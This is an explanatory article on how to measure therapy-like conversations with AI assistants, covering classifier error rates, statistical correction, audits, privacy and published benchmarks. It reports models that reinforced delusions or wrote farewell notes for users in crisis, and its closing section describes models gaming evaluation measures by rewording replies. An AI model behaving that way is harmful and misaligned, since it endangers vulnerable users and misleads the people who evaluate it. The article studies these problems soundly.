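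In a related check, Anthropic had Claude judge separately whether each of 116,015 conversations that were not about producing content was emotionally significant to the user. Of the conversations it judged significant, 86% also fell into at least one of the study's categories. This is only moderately reassuring, because the same model made both judgements.

The coder then labels the remaining conversations. To measure therapeutic acts, it would have to label each of the assistant's replies, using a scheme such as MULTI. Anthropic's coder instead labelled whole conversations as psychotherapy or counselling, coaching, interpersonal advice, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. The final set contained 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the sample.

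The rule for which conversations count can affect the measured rate more than the choice of coder. McBain and colleagues scored 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations for *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (2026). According to epocrates, 0.21% qualified when the rule required a real person seeking help for a psychological problem, and 4.90% qualified when it required only a mention of mental health.

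In the audit, clinicians code a random sample of conversations without seeing the program's labels. Anthropic's three raters practised on 11 conversations and then labelled 100 on their own. Their agreement with Claude was 93.9% on the content screen and 84.3% on the type of conversation. As with rare interpretations, these percentages mean little without knowing how common each label was. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues found 83.3% agreement between experts and an automated judge, with a kappa of 0.667. Together, these two figures suggest the cases were split about evenly between yes and no, which would not be true of therapy-like talk in a random sample.

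The clinicians' judgements are also an imperfect standard. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If half the replies were undesirable, kappa would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

The next step is to correct the flagged rate for the errors that the audit found. The published result should include the rule for what counts, the dates, the version of the coder, its error rates, and the rate before and after correction. Without these, nobody can tell whether next year's figure is comparable. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change significantly as its definitions and methods change.

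### One million conversations

A coder's sensitivity is the share of therapy-like conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of other conversations it doesn't flag. Suppose a company uses a coder with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 on 1,000,000 conversations, of which 3% are actually therapy-like (the base rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
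| Therapy-like | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Other | 48,500 | 921,500 | 970,000 |
| Total | 75,500 | 924,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 27,000 of the 75,500 flags are correct, or about 36%. A company that published the raw figure would report a rate of 7.55%, two and a half times the true rate.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which have the same problem. The flagged rate is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

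flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.0755 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.0255 ÷ 0.85, which recovers the true 3%.

The formula works only if the company knows its coder's specificity very precisely. Assuming a specificity of 0.96 gives a corrected rate of 4.1%, while 0.93 gives 0.7% and 0.92 gives an impossible negative rate. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 0.80 would still give 3.4%.

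An audit of a hundred conversations can't provide that precision. If clinicians read 100 ordinary conversations and found that the coder had wrongly flagged five, its specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.89 to 0.98. They would have to read about 7,300 to estimate a specificity of 0.95 to within half a percentage point.

Sampling the flagged and unflagged conversations separately is cheaper. Clinicians could read 1,000 of the 75,500 flagged conversations and 5,000 of the others. They would find about 360 therapy-like conversations in the first group and 16 in the second. Scaling up those counts would give an estimate that 3% of all conversations are therapy-like, plus or minus about 0.3 percentage points. A second automated pass over the flagged conversations would also remove some false alarms, but it could miss others because two language models may make errors on the same sentences.

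The study by McBain and colleagues shows how hard this is in practice. Two people read 370 conversations and disagreed on 22, which a third person decided. According to epocrates, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, and 67% of the conversations it flagged did concern mental health. These figures imply that roughly 10% of the 370 conversations concerned mental health, about twice the highest rate the classifier found in the whole collection, 4.90%. Either the 370 must have contained an unusually high share of such conversations, or the readers used a looser rule. If the specificity had also been 95% in the whole collection, false alarms alone could have accounted for the entire 4.90%.

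Anthropic's 2.9% allows fewer false alarms. A coder with a specificity of 0.95 would have flagged about 5% of conversations even if none qualified, so the specificity must have been above 0.97. But with a sensitivity of 0.90, the true rate would be about 1% if the specificity was 0.98 and about 2% if it was 0.99.

False alarms are an even larger problem for live safeguards, because emergencies are rarer than therapy-like talk. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, which is 500 in every million. A detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99 would find 450 of them and raise 9,995 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. That rate may be acceptable if an alarm only displays a helpline number.

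### When a new version only sounds different

The correction assumes that the coder's error rates stay the same, but a new version of the assistant can change them. Suppose the new version restates each request before answering, and the coder mistakes some of these restatements for reflections. The coder's specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.94. The true rate is still 3%, but the coder now flags 85,200 conversations in a million instead of 75,500. If the company keeps using 0.95 in the formula, it will conclude that therapy-like conversation has risen from 3% to 4.1%.

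A change of style can also hide a real increase. If the new version words its reflections more plainly and the coder often misses them, sensitivity might fall from 0.90 to 0.70. If the true rate also rose from 3% to 4%, the coder would flag 7.6% of conversations, almost the same share as before.

A company can protect itself by repeating the audit for each version, with clinicians who don't know which version wrote each reply. It also has to keep the users comparable. January's users may be more anxious than July's, or a popular news story may send thousands of people to the assistant with the same worry. If the company randomly assigned users to the old or new version during the same fortnight, those influences would affect both groups equally.

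Developers more often compare versions on prepared tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, compares an updated GPT-5 with the version of 15 August 2025 on mental health and emotional reliance. Prepared tests keep the difficulty constant, but an automated judge can still misread one version more often than the other because their styles differ.

### Many short chats by one user

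Scoring each chat separately can miss a pattern that runs across many of them. Suppose a user asks about panic for five minutes every night for six weeks. Each of the 42 chats may contain a sympathetic sentence or a tip, but not both, so none would meet the two-act rule. Read together, the chats could show an assistant following one symptom, hearing how the last exercise went and suggesting another. They could also show that the user needs the same reassurance every night, which would be a reason for concern even if each reply was harmless.

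A random sample of conversations will rarely reveal such a series. If a company samples one conversation in a hundred, it has only about a 7% chance of picking two or more of those 42. In Anthropic's sample, users had on average no more than 1.15 conversations in any category. That makes the sample good for estimating rates, since a few heavy users could not have skewed them, but of little use for studying dependence. Anthropic did not analyze the data by user and says that this makes emotional dependence difficult to study. To find such series, a company would have to sample users and code everything each of them wrote over, say, a month.

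Developers have started to link information across conversations to detect danger. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Those gains are hard to judge without the starting rates. The notes cover only suicide, self-harm and violence, so they would not record that a user had received six weeks of advice about panic.

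### What developers and outside groups measure now

OpenAI has published the most detailed estimates of distress among an assistant's users. It gave separate rates for users and messages in October 2025.

| Sign in the conversation | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency involving psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
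| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The suicide figure for users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The percentages are small, but OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than a billion. If the 2025 rate of 0.15% still held, that would be at least 1.5 million people a week.

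These measures cover danger and attachment on the user's side. OpenAI also estimates how often ChatGPT's replies fall short of the behavior it wants in such conversations, but it does not report how often the replies contain reflections or exercises.

Developers have also published figures on what conversations are about. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025, in which 1.9% dealt with relationships and personal reflection. It also cites an Anthropic study of a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, in which about 6% involved requests for personal guidance.

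The rise from Anthropic's 2.9% in 2025 to 6% in 2026 does not show that emotional use doubled, because the newer figure includes requests for guidance that the 2025 study would probably not have counted, such as whether to refinance a mortgage. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that 27% of the newer conversations were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

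The 2025 study came close to measuring a therapeutic act with its "pushback" label, which it applied to Claude's responses in fewer than 10% of supportive conversations. The label covers challenges to a user's negative view of themselves, as in cognitive therapy. It also covers refusals to give dangerous diet advice, so the rate doesn't measure how often Claude made therapeutic challenges. Another label recorded whether Claude referred the user to a professional or another authoritative source.

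Anthropic also measured whether users sounded more positive at the end of a conversation than at the start, and found a slight improvement. This is weak evidence of a therapeutic effect, as Anthropic acknowledges, because people may describe a problem first and then discuss it more neutrally. The measure could also count a person in growing danger as improving, because the coder's instructions are to judge only how a feeling is expressed, and they include "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive statement.

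Outside groups have mostly tested assistants on simulated users. Transluce's August 2026 evaluation covered 77 model variants in more than 50,000 conversations with 157 simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that more than 30 clinical experts had helped to define. Half of those behaviours have well-understood effects on people in crisis, and the other half are more exploratory.

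The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36% of conversations, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as writing a farewell note. Axios adds that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, as when a model recommends support and then writes the note. A monitor should code help and harm separately, because the recommendation could cancel out the note in a single score.

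Other simulated tests have similar aims. SIM-VAIL, the benchmark that the Ash team used, assessed nine chatbots on 13 kinds of risk in 810 conversations (Becker's Behavioral Health, *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*). Some tests cover only suicidal thoughts. In these, one model plays users with assigned backgrounds, and clinicians supply the rubric for scoring the chatbot's replies. All these tests are meant to measure whether a chatbot is safe, not whether it provides therapy or helps.

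ImpactBench is broader, with 809 measures of desirable and undesirable behaviour across learning, relationships, health and other subjects. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench evaluates whether replies are helpful and safe, and goes beyond emergencies to conversations about everyday stress or difficult relationships. More than 80 licensed experts helped develop it.

| Source | Conversations | Mainly measures | Therapeutic acts |
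|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Real, Claude | Topics and types of support | Referral, and challenges mixed with refusals |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Real and test, ChatGPT | Signs of crisis and attachment, undesired replies | No separate rates |
| McBain and colleagues | Real and public, ChatGPT | Topic, help-seeking, clinical language, distress | None |
| Transluce | Simulated | Harmful and helpful behaviour in a crisis | A few, such as connecting users with human support |
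| SIM-VAIL | Simulated | Harms | None as such |
| Archiwaranguprok and colleagues | Simulated | Benefits and harms | Some supportive behaviour |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Realistic test conversations | Quality and safety of replies | Not as a profile of acts |

With measures like these, developers can estimate how often people bring them distress, but not how often the assistant responds as a therapist might.

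### Privacy

Someone who tells an assistant about their panic attacks may not have agreed to let a psychologist read the conversation. Coding conversations by user is even more intrusive, because a month of labeled conversations resembles a medical file on someone who never visited a clinic.

Most monitoring does not require anyone to read an identifiable conversation. A program can classify the text inside the company and release only totals. Anthropic used a tool called Clio, which anonymises and groups conversations before anyone sees the results. Axios reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised patterns from users' chats rather than the chats themselves.

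This works well for coding but less well for the audit, because somebody has to read real conversations to find out how often the coder is wrong. Anthropic's raters read only conversations that users had opted to share, for example by sending feedback or reporting a bug. That respects users' choices, but the coder's error rates may differ on conversations that users did not share. Public collections such as the one McBain and colleagues used have the same weakness.

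A company could instead invite a random sample of users to donate a month of conversations, with names and other identifying details removed, for clinicians to read. It could compare the automated scores of those who accepted with the totals for those who refused. People with the most painful conversations might still be the least willing to take part, but the company would at least know how many had refused.

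A live safeguard can't be anonymous, because the company has to act in a particular person's chat. OpenAI says it keeps its safety summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. Keeping such records is easier to justify for signs of suicide risk than for which users receive sympathetic replies. To estimate rates and compare versions of the assistant, a company can delete the individual labels once it has added them up.

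### Training towards the score

OpenAI uses the same written guides to teach its models how to respond in sensitive conversations and to measure how well they respond. A model trained this way can learn to score well on the measure without getting better at handling these conversations.

Therapeutic acts would be especially easy to disguise. To lower its count of advice, a company could train its assistant to write "Some people find that slow breathing helps" instead of "Try breathing slowly". Under verbal response modes, the first is a statement of fact and the second an advisement, but the user learns the same exercise. To raise its count of reflections, the company could have the assistant add "That sounds exhausting" to every reply. The experiment that offered models therapeutic moves as tools shows that an act profile can change readily, even without training.

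Developers can fairly answer that models improve by training towards a good standard. If clinicians want an assistant to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and it learns to do so from their guide, users are better off. This argument is convincing when the code records the behaviour people want, but much less so when the coded behaviour is only a sign of something else, as a reflection is a sign that the speaker has understood.

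OpenAI's published results show why outside checks are needed. In its automated test of difficult mental health conversations, 27% of the earlier GPT-5's replies met OpenAI's standard, compared with 92% of the updated model's. Clinicians found 39% fewer undesired replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o. Because the two comparisons use different baselines, the gap between them doesn't prove that the model had merely learned the test. But the clinicians came from a network whose members also wrote ideal responses and gave OpenAI feedback, so their ratings were not fully independent either.

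Transluce's results are better evidence that recent models have really improved, at least with simulated users in crisis. Transluce has released its simulated users, scoring rubrics and transcripts, which lets other researchers check the work. Developers can also train on these materials, so future rounds of testing will need new ones.

An outside group could keep a second set of conversations and codes private and have clinicians who had no role in the training score the replies. Suppose a model's score rises by 30 points on the company's measure. If it rises by 25 on the private one, most of the improvement probably carries over to new conversations. If it rises by only three, most of the improvement is specific to the company's test.
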